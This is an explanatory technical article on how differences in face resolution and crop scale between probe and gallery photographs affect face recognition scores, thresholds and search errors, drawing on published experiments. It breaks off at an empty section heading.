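# Image resolution mismatch between probe and gallery photographs in face recognition

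## How face matching works and where image scale enters it

Face recognition software judges whether two faces belong to the same person by comparing a new photograph, the probe, with one or more stored photographs, the gallery. A resolution mismatch occurs when the face covers far more pixels in one photograph than in the other, as when police compare a frame from a street camera with a custody photograph. A related mismatch occurs when the two faces fill different shares of the images that the software finally compares. Either mismatch can lower the similarity score of two photographs of the same person and cause the system to reject the right person or rank a stranger above them.

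*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides the work of a face recognition system into enrolment and recognition. At enrolment, the system reduces a photograph of a known person to a compact numerical description and stores it. At recognition, it reduces the probe in the same way and compares the two descriptions. Many systems store only the description, and without the original photographs an operator cannot later crop or resize the gallery differently.

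### From photograph to score

The probe might be a surveillance frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and the gallery photograph a portrait taken at enrolment. Both go through the same steps. A detector draws a box around each face in the image. A landmark finder, often part of the same program, then locates five points on the face: the centres of the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth.

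Alignment comes next. The software holds a template, which is a list of five standard positions for those points in a small square image, and it looks for the movement of the photograph that brings the five landmarks closest to the template. *InsightTok* (2026), a paper on image generation that borrows the procedure, writes the movement as

T(u) = sRu + t

where u is a point in the photograph, R rotates it, t shifts it, and s is a single number that enlarges or reduces the whole picture. Five landmarks supply ten coordinates, while the transform has only four numbers to adjust (an angle, a scale and two shifts), so the fit is nearly always a compromise. The transform cannot stretch the face in one direction only, and the proportions of the face survive it.

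The software then cuts out the square and fills it with pixel values computed from the photograph. Alignment, cropping and resizing are often one operation in code, so they are easy to confuse. The last step rescales the pixel values. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025), for example, converts them from the range 0 to 255 to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This changes brightness and contrast but not image size. All the steps before the network make up the front end.

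The neural network receives the square crop and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used crops of 112 by 112 pixels and embeddings of 512 numbers, and both sizes remain common. Da Hora (2026), who argues in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* for abandoning face recognition altogether, describes how such a system reduces a surveillance scene of about two million pixel values to five landmarks, then a crop of 12,544 pixels, then 512 numbers, and finally one score.

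The score is usually the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. For embeddings a and b it is

cos θ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1. With two entries instead of 512, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the first to (6, 8) gives 48/50, which is again 0.96, since only the angle between the two lists matters. Deng and colleagues build the same property into training by setting all embeddings to one length.

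Some publications report cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. Some software stores squared Euclidean distance, which is twice the cosine distance when embeddings have length one. A similarity of 0.72, a cosine distance of 0.28 and a squared distance of 0.56 are the same result, so readers comparing published thresholds have to check which measure each publication uses.

### Four quantities called size or resolution

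In writing on face recognition, "size" and "resolution" refer to four quantities that can vary separately. The table gives invented but realistic values for the two photographs above, with the face filling the full width of the crop for simplicity.

| Quantity | What it measures | Surveillance frame | Enrolment portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| File dimensions | Pixels in the whole image | 1,920 × 1,080 | 600 × 800 |
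| Face resolution | Pixels across the face as captured | 24 | 224 |
| Crop scale | How large the face is within the image that the network receives | Set by the template | Set by the template |
| Input size | Pixels in the image that the network accepts | 112 × 112 | 112 × 112 |

The dimensions of an image file are a poor guide to the resolution of the face in it. The surveillance frame in the table has more than four times as many pixels as the portrait, but its face is less than an eighth as wide. The width of the face in the file is not always reliable either, because somebody may have enlarged the picture before saving it. Face resolution means the number of pixels the camera recorded across the face, which enlargement does not increase.

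Many authors give face resolution as the number of pixels between the eyes, which does not depend on where the crop ends. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a face image reduced to 18 by 18 pixels has about 6 pixels between the eyes, and one reduced to 14 by 14 has about 5. The eyes are thus roughly a third of the crop width apart. At that ratio, the 24-pixel face has about 8 pixels between the eyes and the 224-pixel face about 75. One publication may therefore give a face's resolution as 18 pixels and another may give the same face's as 6.

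Crop scale depends on the front end. An aligned crop fixes the scale, apart from landmark-fitting error, because the template puts the eyes and mouth in the same places every time. Other front ends let it vary. For example, in *Cross-Resolution Learning for Face Recognition*, Massoli, Amato and Falchi (2019) resized the shorter side of each training image to 256 pixels and cut out a random region of 224 by 224 pixels. Neither step moves the eyes to a standard position, so the size of the face within the crop depends on how tightly the original picture framed it. Two systems can therefore take the same photograph, with the same face resolution, and pass faces of different sizes to their networks, and this difference alone can change the score.

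Input size is set by the network and can change while crop scale stays the same. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (Hurtik and Sochor, 2026), a technical report from the face recognition vendor Innovatrics, defines its template at 112 by 112 pixels and multiplies the template's coordinates by the new size divided by 112 to produce crops from 64 to 224 pixels wide. The eyes are twice as many pixels apart in the 224-pixel crop as in the 112-pixel crop, but the face fills the same share of the picture.

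Faces of different resolutions end up at the same input size, which hides the difference between them. To reach 112 pixels, the front end enlarges the 24-pixel face about 4.7 times and halves the 224-pixel face. The smaller face has 576 captured pixels to fill 12,544 places, or nearly 22 places per pixel. The larger face has 50,176 captured pixels for the same 12,544 places, or four pixels per place. Enlargement fills the extra places by interpolation. The common bilinear method computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest captured ones. This makes a smooth picture but adds no new measurement of the face, so the enlarged crop lacks fine detail that the reduced one still has.

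Both crops are still arrays of the same shape, so a program that checks for 112 by 112 pixels will accept both, and a log of only those dimensions won't show the difference. It does appear in s, the scale factor from the alignment step, which is about 4.7 for the small face and 0.5 for the large one. Anyone testing a system can record s, or the distance between the eyes in the original photograph, before the software discards it. If someone enlarged the file earlier, both figures will suggest more detail than the photograph contains. The scale factor also multiplies landmark errors. An eye centre that is one pixel out in the small face ends up almost five pixels out in the crop, compared with half a pixel for the large face.

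### Thresholds and error rates

The operator sets a threshold, and the system declares two photographs to be of the same person if their similarity score reaches it. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which describes a system for finding missing people in crowds, sets the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.72 after trials on 200 pairs of photographs. That value applies only to that system, since another network may distribute its scores quite differently.

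Errors come in two sorts. A mated pair is two photographs of the same person and a non-mated pair is two photographs of different people. At a threshold T,

false non-match rate, FNMR(T) = mated pairs scoring below T / all mated pairs

false match rate, FMR(T) = non-mated pairs scoring T or more / all non-mated pairs

If a system rejects 30 of 1,000 mated pairs, its false non-match rate is 3%. If it accepts 10 of a million non-mated pairs, its false match rate is 0.001%. Raising the threshold, T, never increases the false match rate and never reduces the false non-match rate. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the best-known public tests, gives both rates as functions of T. (NIST has since split the programme in two, and its *Face Technology Evaluations* page lists the recognition tests as FRTE.) Patrick Grother, who ran the tests, said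 in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can express an algorithm's accuracy.

Testers usually choose the threshold that gives a tolerable false match rate, say one in 10,000, and then measure the false non-match rate at that threshold. Both rates describe the kind of image pairs tested. If every pair consisted of two sharp portraits, the rates for a portrait paired with a street-camera frame remain unknown.

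### One comparison or a search

In one-to-one verification, the person claims an identity, as a traveller does by handing over a passport, and the system makes one comparison against one threshold. In one-to-many identification, there is no claimed identity, so the system compares the probe with the whole gallery and sorts the results by similarity. The rank-one identification rate is the share of probes for which the most similar gallery photograph shows the right person. It is meaningful only for probes whose subjects are in the gallery. Kim and colleagues use the term "closed retrieval" for a search that assumes the subject is in the gallery. An open search has to allow for people who are not, so it needs a threshold as well as a ranking.

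Verification and search can fail independently. With a threshold of 0.50, if the right person scores 0.41 and the highest-scoring stranger 0.38, search ranks the right person first but verification rejects the pair. If the right person scores 0.55 and a stranger 0.57, verification accepts the right person but search ranks the stranger first. A change of scale that lowers all scores by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged but could push mated pairs below the threshold. The ranking can change only if some scores move more than others. A claim that a system "still works" on small faces is therefore hard to assess without knowing which task it refers to.

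Operators also use the ranking in different ways. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) contrast two cases in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*. An investigator with a crime-scene photograph sets the threshold at zero and looks through a list of candidates, while the operator of a watchlist of deported people needs a high threshold because hardly anyone passing the camera is on the list. A zero threshold can, at worst, lead to a wrongful arrest, because the search always returns somebody, even when the person in the probe was never enrolled. Pangelinan and colleagues point out that an investigator cannot know beforehand whether the person is enrolled.

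Large galleries also need much stricter thresholds. A false match rate of one in a million may be acceptable for a door lock, but it would produce about 12 false matches in every search of a gallery of 12 million people. Grother and colleagues calculate that limiting false alarms to one search in 400 in a gallery of that size requires a rate of about one in 5 billion per comparison. A mated pair needs a high score to pass such a threshold, so a modest loss of similarity that would not matter when unlocking a phone may be enough to lose the match.

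### Where mismatched photographs come from

Enrolment photographs are usually taken close to the camera with the subject's cooperation, while later photographs are often taken from farther away or without cooperation. Massoli and colleagues name forensic work and surveillance as the typical settings in which a small probe face is compared with a large gallery face, and *FaceMoE* (2026) describes this difference in size as normal for low-resolution face recognition. The standard example is comparing a surveillance frame with a passport or custody photograph.

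Border control and detention produce less extreme resolution mismatches. NIST's tests compare webcam pictures with custody photographs, and compare pictures from immigration lanes and self-service kiosks with visa portraits. These pairs differ in pose and lighting as well as pixel count, so a high error rate on them does not by itself show an effect of resolution.

Photographs on the web vary just as much. Someone searching other people's snapshots for the person in a profile picture may be looking for a face in the background of a party photo. The faces in TinyFace, a test collection drawn from the web, average 20 by 16 pixels, according to Massoli and colleagues.

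The gallery photograph can be the one with the small face. In the missing-person system of *Drishti AI-Event Guardian*, a relative uploads what may well be a good portrait, and the software compares it with faces from the crowd cameras. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so swapping the two photographs doesn't change a verification score. It can change a search result, because the correct match must then outscore other gallery faces that are also small.

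A resolution mismatch is a difference between two images, so a small face alone does not create one. Two frames from one street camera, each with a face 24 pixels wide, form an equal-resolution pair, and both crops are enlarged by the same amount. One of those frames and a custody photograph form a cross-resolution pair. Phone unlocking also mostly produces equal-resolution pairs, but at high resolution, because the same camera takes both pictures at about arm's length.

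## How match scores change when one face has fewer pixels

A street-camera face and a custody photograph reach the network as crops of the same size, but the street-camera crop holds far less detail. In any digital picture, the finest pattern a row of pixels can show is alternating light and dark pixels. Each light-dark pair is one cycle, so a face captured N pixels wide carries at most N/2 cycles of detail across its width. A face 112 pixels wide can carry 56 cycles, while a face 14 pixels wide can carry only 7.

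### What downsampling removes

Downsampling means reducing a picture to fewer pixels. To turn a 112-pixel crop into a 14-pixel one, the software computes one new pixel from roughly every 8-by-8 block of old ones. Many different blocks have the same average, so the 64 old values can't be recovered from the new one. Enlarging the picture back to 112 pixels doesn't restore the lost detail, and it still holds at most 7 cycles of light and dark across its width. Wong, Sanderson and colleagues (2013) write in *Dynamic Amelioration of Resolution Mismatches for Local Feature Based Identity Inference* that enlargement can also introduce artefacts.

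Knoche's doctoral dissertation, *Cross-Resolution Face Verification* (2024), assumes that a person's eyes are 63 mm apart on average. That is about a third of the width of an aligned crop, so the crop spans roughly 190 mm. At 112 pixels wide, each pixel covers 1.7 mm and the finest light-dark cycle, which takes two pixels, covers 3.4 mm, enough to show the line of an eyelid. At 14 pixels, each pixel covers 13.5 mm and the finest cycle covers 27 mm, about the width of an open eye. An eye is then a dark patch one or two pixels wide, which shows roughly where the eye is but not its shape.

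A face also loses pixels as the person moves away from the camera. Its width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance from the lens, so a face 56 pixels wide will be 14 pixels wide if the person stands four times as far away. Knoche uses these two sizes as his example.

Many pictures fall short of the N/2 upper limit. Wong and colleagues point out that a cheap lens or poor focus blurs fine detail before the sensor records anything, so a face can be 100 pixels wide and carry no more detail than a sharp one half that width. Shrinking a picture carelessly can also introduce errors. Good software blurs the picture slightly before discarding pixels, because otherwise patterns too fine for the new size turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing.

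### Accuracy and distance at each resolution

Knoche, Hörmann and Rigoll (2022) report the most detailed measurements of how this loss affects match scores in *Susceptibility to Image Resolution in Face Recognition and Training Strategies*. They trained a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, with the ArcFace method on about 5.8 million full-resolution photographs of some 87,000 people, then tested it on five public sets of image pairs. LFW, the best known, consists of web photographs of public figures. CALFW and AgeDB focus on age differences, CPLFW focuses on pose differences, and CFP-FP pairs frontal views with profiles.

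All the test faces were aligned crops of 112 by 112 pixels. The researchers reduced a crop to a chosen width, as little as 5 pixels, and enlarged it to 112 again, using bicubic interpolation, a smooth method, both times. They did this to both faces of a pair in the equal-resolution condition. For the cross-resolution condition, they degraded one face and left the other sharp, then repeated the test with the roles reversed and averaged the two results. Because the reduction came after alignment, the positions of the eyes and mouth stayed correct, so the experiment isolates the loss of pixels from the landmark errors that a real small face would add.

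At full resolution the network classified 99.23% of LFW pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to almost 55% when both faces were reduced to 5 pixels, and fell further when only one was. Half the pairs show the same person, so guessing gives 50%. These figures overstate how accurate the network would be in deployment, because the researchers looked for the best threshold at each resolution, whereas a deployed system usually has one threshold for all images.

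Accuracy falls most steeply at the smallest widths. Knoche and colleagues also tested LFW pairs in which one face had a random width within a given range. Accuracy was 99.20% for widths from 40 to 112 pixels, 95.89% from 10 to 40, and 77.57% from 5 to 10. Their statement that accuracy below 10 pixels is only slightly above 50% refers to the average over all five test sets. LFW is the easiest of the five, which may account for some of the difference.

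Knoche later reported a run of the same design, with accuracy of 99.50% on LFW at full resolution and between 88.37% and 95.10% on the other four sets. On every set, accuracy held fairly steady down to about 56 pixels, fell sharply below 28 and levelled off near chance at about 7. He compares these sizes with a European standard for surveillance cameras, which specifies one pixel per 4 mm of face for identifying people. This equals an aligned crop about 48 pixels wide, close to where the decline began.

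The cosine distances, where a small value means a close match, explain the accuracy figures. Knoche and colleagues averaged them over all mated and all non-mated LFW pairs at each width and found three ranges.

| Width of the reduced face | Cross-resolution, mated | Cross-resolution, non-mated | Equal-resolution, mated | Equal-resolution, non-mated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 60 pixels | About 0.3 | About 1.0 | About 0.3 | About 1.0 |
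| About 60 to 20 pixels | Rising | About 1.0 | Rising, to about 0.5 at 19 pixels | About 1.0 |
| Below about 20 pixels | Rising towards 1 | Near 1 | Falling towards 0.1 | Falling towards 0.1 |

(The dissertation gives 16 pixels as the lower edge of the first range, but it also starts the second range at 60, so the 16 is probably a slip.)

A distance of 1.0 means that two embeddings are at right angles, as they normally are for two unrelated people. Reducing one or both faces to as few as about 60 pixels hardly changes the distances, so the network evidently makes little use of the extra detail in a sharper crop. Between 60 and 20 pixels, the distance between photographs of the same person grows, while the distance between photographs of different people stays the same. The effect is similar whether one face or both have lost detail.

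When one face is sharp and the other is below 20 pixels, the distance between two photographs of the same person approaches the distance between strangers. When both faces are below 20 pixels, all distances shrink, and strangers score as close matches. At full resolution, most distances were between 0.1 and 0.6 for photographs of the same person and between 0.6 and 1.4 for different people, so a threshold of 0.6 separated them well. With very small faces, the same threshold would reject nearly every same-person pair if only one face was small, and accept nearly every pair, including strangers, if both were.

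At 5 pixels, some mated cross-resolution pairs were farther apart than any non-mated pair. Knoche and colleagues conclude that resolution affects the distance more than identity does at that size. Among equal-resolution pairs, mated pairs still tended to be slightly closer together than non-mated pairs, even at the smallest sizes. As a result, accuracy on LFW was better for equal-resolution pairs than for cross-resolution pairs. This advantage may be specific to LFW, because the dissertation describes the opposite behaviour on the other four datasets.

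This weakness predates deep networks. In a paper that first appeared at a conference in 2010, Wong and colleagues tested a matcher that compared statistics of small image patches. They kept one face of each LFW pair at 64 pixels and reduced the other. Accuracy fell from 74% with both faces at 64 pixels to 70% at 32, 59% at 16 and 53% at 8. They attributed the drop to blur, because an enlarged small face yields different measurements from a large face scaled down to the same size. The matcher was much less accurate than deep networks to begin with, but it too came close to guessing at 8 pixels.

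### Why very poor images end up close together

When two photographs have equally low resolution, the distance between their embeddings falls. Two blurred photographs of different people therefore get a higher match score than two sharp ones, even though they contain less evidence of a match. Knoche and colleagues attribute this to the network's training on sharp photographs, which taught it to separate sharp faces by identity. The training set contained nothing like a face 7 pixels wide, so the network never learned to tell such images apart and gives them all similar embeddings, whoever they show. A sharp face keeps its distinctive embedding, so its distance from a low-resolution one is large.

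A simplified model shows how one cause can raise one distance and lower another. Suppose that a very poor image receives the embedding

e = a·u + b·c, with a² + b² = 1

where u is the embedding that a sharp copy of the same photograph would receive, and c is a direction that all very poor images share. All three have length one, and c is at right angles to the sharp embeddings. The number a says how much of the identity survives. Suppose also that two sharp photographs of one person have a similarity of 0.7 and two of different people a similarity of 0, in line with the averages above. The table shows the results for a = 0.3.

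| Pair | Cosine similarity | With a = 0.3 | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and poor, same person | 0.7a | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Sharp and poor, different people | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Poor and poor, same person | 0.7a² + b² | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Poor and poor, different people | b² | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The shared direction c adds nothing to the match score when only one image is poor, but it dominates the score when both are. A high score between two very poor images therefore mostly reflects that both are poor. The model covers only the smallest sizes and does not reproduce the rise in mated equal-resolution distances that peaked at 19 pixels. Those distances probably rise because moderate loss of detail changes each photograph differently and pushes two pictures of one person apart, while the pull towards c takes over only at smaller sizes.

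The clustering can also cause errors in searches when a gallery contains both sharp and very poor photographs. A very poor probe could score about 0.91 against a stranger's poor photograph and about 0.21 against the right person's sharp portrait, so the search would rank the stranger above the right person. A few bad enrolment pictures could therefore produce false matches for bad probes of many different people.

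Missing detail explains only part of the drop in performance. When the same researchers included small faces in training, the new networks did better at these sizes than the original one. Evidently, small images still contain some information about identity that the original network had not learned to use.

### How a stranger reaches rank one

In a search, the right person has to outscore everyone else in the gallery. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, tested such searches on MORPH, a collection of police-style portraits. Their version had about 127,000 photographs of some 26,000 people. Each person's most recent photograph served as the probe, and the older ones formed the gallery.

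The original probes were 224 pixels wide. The researchers reduced them to 84, 56, 42 and 28 pixels, kept the gallery photographs sharp, and then resized all the images to 112 pixels for the network. They recorded two scores for each probe. The mated score was its highest similarity to any other photograph of the same person, and the non-mated score was its highest similarity to any photograph of anyone else. When the non-mated score was higher, the top match was the wrong person, and the researchers counted a false positive identification even though the right person was in the gallery.

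As the probe images shrank, scores for mated pairs (photos of the same person) fell, while scores for non-mated pairs (photos of different people) barely changed. At 28 pixels, with an ArcFace matcher, the false positive identification rate passed 10% for women. AdaFace and MagFace, two matchers whose training methods take image quality into account, showed the same pattern. Such methods had done well in one-to-one tests but did not do as well in the one-to-many search.

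As the probe loses detail, its embedding moves away from the same person's gallery photographs, and the mated score falls. The non-mated scores change little because each is the highest of thousands. Wherever the embedding moves, someone else in a large gallery will score about as high as the closest stranger did before, though it may well be a different stranger.

Suppose the best stranger scores 0.35 at every resolution, and the right person scores 0.75 with a sharp probe, 0.50 with a reduced one and 0.30 with a very small one. The right person is first in the first two searches and second in the third, though no stranger has gained anything. Real scores vary from probe to probe, and the variation determines how quickly errors build up. If mated and best non-mated scores follow independent bell curves with averages μₘ and μₛ and standard deviations σₘ and σₛ, then

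share of probes with a stranger first = Φ( (μₛ − μₘ) / √(σₘ² + σₛ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The following figures are invented, with μₛ fixed at 0.35, σₛ at 0.05 and σₘ at 0.10.

| Average mated score | Share of probes with a stranger first |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.02% |
| 0.60 | 1.3% |
| 0.45 | 19% |

The first drop of 0.15 adds about one error per hundred searches, and a second drop of the same size adds about 17. This is why a search can look unaffected over a wide range of resolutions and then fail abruptly. Bhatta and colleagues observed a point of abrupt failure for both blur and resolution, and they describe the matching as breaking there.

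A larger gallery brings that point closer. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), a review of research on gallery size, reports that enrolling more people raises the non-mated scores and leaves the mated ones largely unchanged. It also cites tests with 1,000 to 64,000 people in which rank-one performance fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of gallery size. In the invented example, raising the best stranger's average score from 0.35 to 0.40 would increase the error rate from 1.3% to 3.7% at a mated average of 0.60. Low resolution lowers the right person's score and a large gallery raises the best stranger's score, so a result from a small gallery is weak evidence of accuracy in a national one.

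Even with sharp probes, the two groups of women in the MORPH test had a smaller gap between average mated and non-mated scores than the two groups of men. Bhatta and colleagues measured this gap with ArcFace, in units of the scores' typical spread. It was 9.98 for African-American men, 8.50 for Caucasian men, 7.28 for Caucasian women and 6.93 for African-American women. Equalising the number of people and photographs in each group left the order unchanged, but the two groups of women were then almost equal, at 6.84 and 6.82. The same fall in mated scores will cause more errors where the gap is smaller to begin with. That fits the result at low resolution, where the difference between women and men was much larger than the difference between African-American and Caucasian people.

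These rates probably come from better conditions than an investigator would meet. The faces in the experiment were already aligned, and the researchers note that in practice a detector may discard faces that are too small or impossible to align unless an operator marks them by hand.

### What newer matchers change

Newer networks tolerate smaller faces, but their scores still deteriorate, by amounts that vary considerably between designs. Knoche compared several on XQLFW, a version of LFW in which he and his co-workers artificially degraded photographs so that the two faces in a pair differ in quality. The accuracy of an ArcFace network fell from 99.50% on LFW to 74.22% on XQLFW, and that of MagFace from 99.63% to 76.95%. FaceTransformer, a transformer-based design from 2021, fell only from 99.70% to 87.88%. The three are within 0.2 percentage points of each other on LFW, so the standard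 test does not reveal a difference of more than 13 points on mismatched pairs.

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) compares AdaFace with the older FaceNet in searches where each person has several photographs in the gallery. When a search finds the right person, that person's other photographs should also rank near the top. With AdaFace, they still did as probe quality fell, but FaceNet's results became much worse.

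AdaFace also has limits, which Pangelinan and colleagues located quite precisely in 2026. They trained ten copies of an AdaFace network that differed only in their random starting weights, and ran the same searches with each. The probes were MORPH portraits of 2,123 Black men, either sharp or reduced to 18 or 14 pixels, and the gallery photographs stayed sharp. If a probe retains enough information, all ten copies should rank the same man first. The table covers searches in which the man was enrolled, with two gallery photographs per person.

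| Probe | All ten agree, 2,500 people in gallery | All ten agree, 12,500 people in gallery | Average number of different men ranked first, 12,500 people in gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 18 pixels | 91.4% | 84.3% | 1.34 |
| 14 pixels | 46.3% | 33.2% | 3.33 |

Going from 18 pixels to 14 removes only about one pixel between the eyes, or two cycles of detail across the face, yet agreement in the larger gallery drops from 84% to 33%. Bhatta and colleagues described the same kind of breaking point. The larger gallery also gives lower agreement at both reduced sizes. When the man was not enrolled, the ten copies named 4.35 different men on average, even with a sharp probe, and at 14 pixels searches for enrolled men were beginning to resemble those searches.

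Full agreement is a strict test because a single copy with a different answer fails it. At 14 pixels, any two copies agreed on 57% of the enrolled men in the larger gallery, so the individual networks did better than the 33% rate of full agreement suggests. When all ten copies agreed, their match was correct in 97% to 100% of cases. Low resolution harmed scores much more than rankings. With a threshold chosen for sharp probes, the system recognised fewer than 2% of the enrolled men as enrolled, as would be expected if mated scores dropped and non-mated scores did not rise to replace them.

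The experiment included no women. Bhatta and colleagues had found the widest margin for African-American men, so matching may well break down at a larger face size for other groups.

### Faces captured from far away

Tests on real long-range photographs are a useful check because shrinking a sharp portrait by computer gives a cleaner picture than a distant camera does. In *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) recorded 70 volunteers outdoors at up to 100 metres and compared the recordings with enrolment videos from mobile phones. In probes from a camera with a zoom lens, faces were about 210 by 250 pixels, with 55 pixels between the eyes. Faces from cameras without zoom averaged 18 by 22 pixels, with 4 pixels between the eyes.

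The researchers tested four matchers: two sizes of AdaFace, a compact network called EdgeFace and a large transformer called LVFace. The table gives results for probes from the third floor of a building, with three enrolment frames per person. The first column of figures is the false non-match rate at a threshold that had given a 1% false match rate on IJB-C, a standard set of web photographs and video. The second is the equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

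| Matcher | With zoom: false non-match rate | Without zoom: equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, smaller | 1.1% | 37.7% |
| AdaFace, larger | 0.9% | 36.7% |
| EdgeFace | 1.5% | 40.2% |
| LVFace | 0.5% | 43.9% |

The two columns report different measures, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. The people, the distance and the floor of the building were the same in both cases. Cameras and file formats differed, but the comparison still comes closer than most field tests to isolating the effect of the number of pixels on the face. Distance was not the main cause, because the same matchers worked well at 100 metres when the lens supplied enough pixels.

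LVFace was the best of the four with zoom and the worst without. Komaty and colleagues suggest that large networks degrade more than light ones such as EdgeFace when fine detail disappears, because they rely on it more. Their third-floor figures only partly support this, since the larger AdaFace network outperformed both the smaller one and EdgeFace. The four were also trained on different data, which may matter as much as their size. A ranking of matchers based on sharp faces can reverse on small ones.

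Camera angle also made a difference. With the camera at ground level and faces of the same 18 by 22 pixels, the best matchers accepted about 80% of mated comparisons at the 1% threshold. Reaching that rate required combining 40 video frames of each probe and ten enrolment frames. Combining several poor frames can apparently make up for some of the information missing from each.

BRIAR, a US government research programme, covers longer distances and worse conditions. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes BRIAR footage filmed from up to 1,000 metres away, some of it by drones at heights of up to 400 metres. The paper's system, FarSight, accepted 66.4% of mated pairs on the difficult footage with visible faces when it used the face alone, at a false match rate of 0.1%. Its predecessor accepted 48.5%. A 2025 NIST test on BRIAR footage used a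 gallery with a single frontal portrait of each person. Four systems missed between 32% and 66% of enrolled people at a threshold that let 1% of searches for unenrolled people return a false match.

Low pixel counts probably explain only part of these misses. Liu and colleagues give the distance between the eyes in BRIAR footage as 15 to 100 pixels, which corresponds to aligned crops of about 45 pixels or more. In Knoche and colleagues' experiment, matching was little or no worse with faces of that size. The BRIAR faces are also affected by motion, steep camera angles and air turbulence, which can blur away detail that the image has enough pixels to show. A tester who recorded only the distance between the eyes would therefore expect much better results than these systems achieved.

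People judging footage by eye can also underestimate how recognisable a face is to a network. *TransFIRA+* (2026), a paper on predicting whether a given network will recognise a given image, reports that many BRIAR frames look badly degraded but are still recognisable to modern networks.

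## How match scores change when faces are cropped at different scales

Crop scale can cause a mismatch even between two sharp photographs. Suppose two cameras each record a face 200 pixels wide, and the front end crops them so that the face fills 60% of the width of one crop and 90% of the other. When both crops are resized to 112 pixels wide, the faces are 67 and 101 pixels wide, with eyes about 22 and 34 pixels apart. Knoche and colleagues found that losing pixels hardly affects match scores as long as the width stays above about 60 pixels, so a large drop in similarity between these two crops would come mainly from the difference in scale.

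### Why a network responds to crop scale

The front end of a face recognition system usually crops every training face with the same template. In the standard 112-pixel template for ArcFace networks, the eyes are about 35 pixels apart and the mouth corners are about 92 pixels from the top. No training crop has eyes 22 pixels apart, so the network isn't trained to give a face at that scale the same embedding as the same face at the standard scale.

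The network's design adds to the problem because its convolutional filters have a fixed size in pixels. A filter that responds strongly to the corner of an eye at the training size responds less when the eye is two-thirds that size. The last layer of an ArcFace network is also sensitive to position, because it has separate weights for each cell of a 7-by-7 grid, and a cell corresponds to about 16 pixels of the crop's width. If the face is too small, the eyes and mouth move towards the middle, and the layer applies weights to them that it learned for other parts of the face.

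Kim, Yun and Ro (2022) give this difference between training and test crops as one reason why networks do worse in practice than on benchmarks (*Face Shape-Guided Deep Feature Alignment for Face Recognition Robust to Face Misalignment*). In an early example, *FaceNet* (2015), the network classified 98.87% of LFW pairs correctly when it received a fixed square from the centre of each picture. Aligning the faces first with a face detector raised this to 99.63%, removing two-thirds of the errors.

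### How one wrong landmark rescales the whole face

Some front ends align a face on the eyes alone. They compute the scale factor as

s = distance between the eyes in the template / distance between the detected eyes

If the eyes are 8 pixels apart and the detector places one of them a pixel too far out, the measured distance is 9 pixels. The scale factor is then 11% too small, and so is the face in the crop. The same one-pixel error on a face with 75 pixels between the eyes changes the scale by only 1.3%.

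If one of five landmarks is misplaced, the other four reduce the resulting error but don't remove it. The table compares the two methods. The five-landmark figures use the standard ArcFace template and a least-squares fit.

| Error by the detector | True eye distance | Face too small by, two eyes | Face too small by, five landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eye 1 pixel too far out | 8 pixels | 11% | 3% |
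| Both eyes 1 pixel too far out | 8 pixels | 20% | 6% |
| One eye 1 pixel too far out | 75 pixels | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Both eyes 1 pixel too far out | 75 pixels | 2.6% | 0.6% |

The effect of a landmark error on the crop depends on the error's direction. When the detector places one eye too high, the crop mostly tilts, and when it places all the landmarks too far left, the face moves sideways without changing size. The nose lies close to the centre of the five points, so an error there shifts the face but barely rescales it.

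Real landmark errors can be much larger than a pixel. In *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition*, Kim, Su and colleagues (2024) compared a detector's landmarks with human markings on photographs from WiderFace, a face detection dataset. They show examples in which one or two landmarks were off by more than 5% and the scale and position of the whole crop visibly changed. Small faces are at risk both because they have less detail and because their landmarks are harder to find.

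Eye positions marked by hand are not exact either. Dutta (2015), in *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality*, compared the positions that two institutions had marked on 1,160 frontal photographs, in which the eyes were about 70 pixels apart on average. After he removed any constant offset, the horizontal positions agreed to within 1 pixel in about half of cases and to within 4 pixels in 99%. He concludes that a system that uses the eyes to align faces should tolerate at least 4 pixels of error at that size, or about 6% of the distance between the eyes.

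The automatic eye detector in FaceVACS, a commercial system, was nearly as consistent as the human markers, but it placed the eyes about 3 pixels away from their marks vertically. Dutta attributes this to a different definition of the eye centre. Performance dropped considerably in four of the five matchers he tested when he used hand-marked eyes for training and enrolment but FaceVACS to align the probes. When he used FaceVACS throughout, performance was comparable to the results with hand-marked eyes. A constant vertical offset moves the face without rescaling it, so this example concerns position, but it shows that changing detectors after enrolment can cause a mismatch even if the new detector is accurate.

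### Widening or tightening both crops

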